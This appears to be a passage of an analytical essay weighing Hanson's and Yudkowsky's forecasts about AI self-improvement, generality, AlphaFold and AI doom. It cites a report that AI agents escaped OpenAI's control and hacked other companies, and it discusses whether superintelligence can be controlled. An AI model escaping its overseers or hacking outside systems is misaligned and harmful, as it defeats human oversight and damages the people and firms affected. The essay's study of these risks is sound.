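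Yudkowsky better predicted how broad a single AI system's abilities could be. Hanson expected a great many teams to build the pieces of a broadly capable AI, but a single company can now train one network that writes code, translates and answers questions about law. One commenter who scored both men called general architectures an "obvious advantage" for Yudkowsky, and considered the importance of computing power and huge investment an equally obvious advantage for Hanson.

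Yudkowsky had also guessed that AI needed about ten more insights, or perhaps only one or two important ones, to reach human level. The reviewer thought progress looked more like Hanson's many small improvements, and cited OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's remark that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in a hundred little ways. A commenter replied that GPT-4 mostly used more computing power, and that someone would soon match it with very simple code and at most two new insights. The reviewer seems to give Hanson too much credit, since the transformer may account for most of the gain in software efficiency up to 2023.

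Language models fit neither man's forecasts very well. One fairly simple system became general, as Yudkowsky expected, but it needed the enormous computing power and human knowledge that Hanson had emphasised. Generality should increase the returns on cognitive reinvestment, because a model that gets better at everything also gets better at AI research, but the cost makes it harder for a small team to get those returns alone.

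Protein structure prediction shows that a narrow system can sometimes solve a problem before a self-improving AI does. In the 2013 report's scenario, an AI improves itself until it can predict the shapes of proteins, then uses proteins to build molecular factories. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved the prediction problem, coming close to laboratory accuracy for most of the proteins in an international test. It was a specialised program that learned from structures biologists had spent decades measuring, and it didn't improve itself.

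Yudkowsky was right that AI could predict the shapes of proteins, and AlphaFold weakens the suspicion that problems about proteins require hopelessly long searches. But its success also means that this ability isn't a sign of a foom. Designing a molecular factory is much harder than predicting a given protein's shape. AlphaFold also provides no evidence about k, since being good at proteins doesn't help a program design its successor.

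### What they say now

Yudkowsky's recent work is mainly about whether anyone could control a superintelligence. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Decoder's *If anyone builds it everyone dies researchers warn* quotes the book's claim that everyone will die if anybody builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques". This claim depends on how people build the AI, not on how fast it improves. Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, reports the book's argument that companies are building software they don't understand, in a process closer to alchemy than science.

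In an August 2026 debate with the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving, Yudkowsky said he expected that making superintelligence safe was beyond current human institutions (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). A month later, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) described how AI agents had escaped from OpenAI's control and hacked other companies that summer. These incidents are evidence about how well companies control AI, not about how many further improvements one improvement leads to.

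Yudkowsky has also called for an international ban on very large clusters of AI chips. The reviewer took this as a sign that he had at least partly changed his mind about hardware, because such a ban would encourage people to look for better algorithms and would do little good if a desktop were enough.

People disagree about how much credit Yudkowsky's record earns him. In a blog post about Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he had "failed to see as far ahead as they did" and should change his views. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) consider the book the closest thing to a standard case for AI doom, but complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that its case can't be falsified. The 2023 reviewer had a similar complaint about both Hanson and Yudkowsky, and described searching 700 pages for clear predictions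 as painful.

In a 2023 post quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson wrote that if past trends continue, the world economy will probably enter a transition "sometime in the next few centuries". The transition would last roughly a decade, and afterwards the economy might double every few months or faster. He still expected a new growth mode, but a slower one than in 2008, when he had forecast doublings every week to every month.

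Hanson's estimate of the danger is harder to compare with Yudkowsky's. The reviewer put Hanson's chance of AI doom below 1 percent and Yudkowsky's above 99 percent. Several commenters objected that Hanson expects AIs to replace humans eventually but doesn't regard this as doom. One recalled him giving about a 30 percent chance of human extinction within a year of human-level AI.
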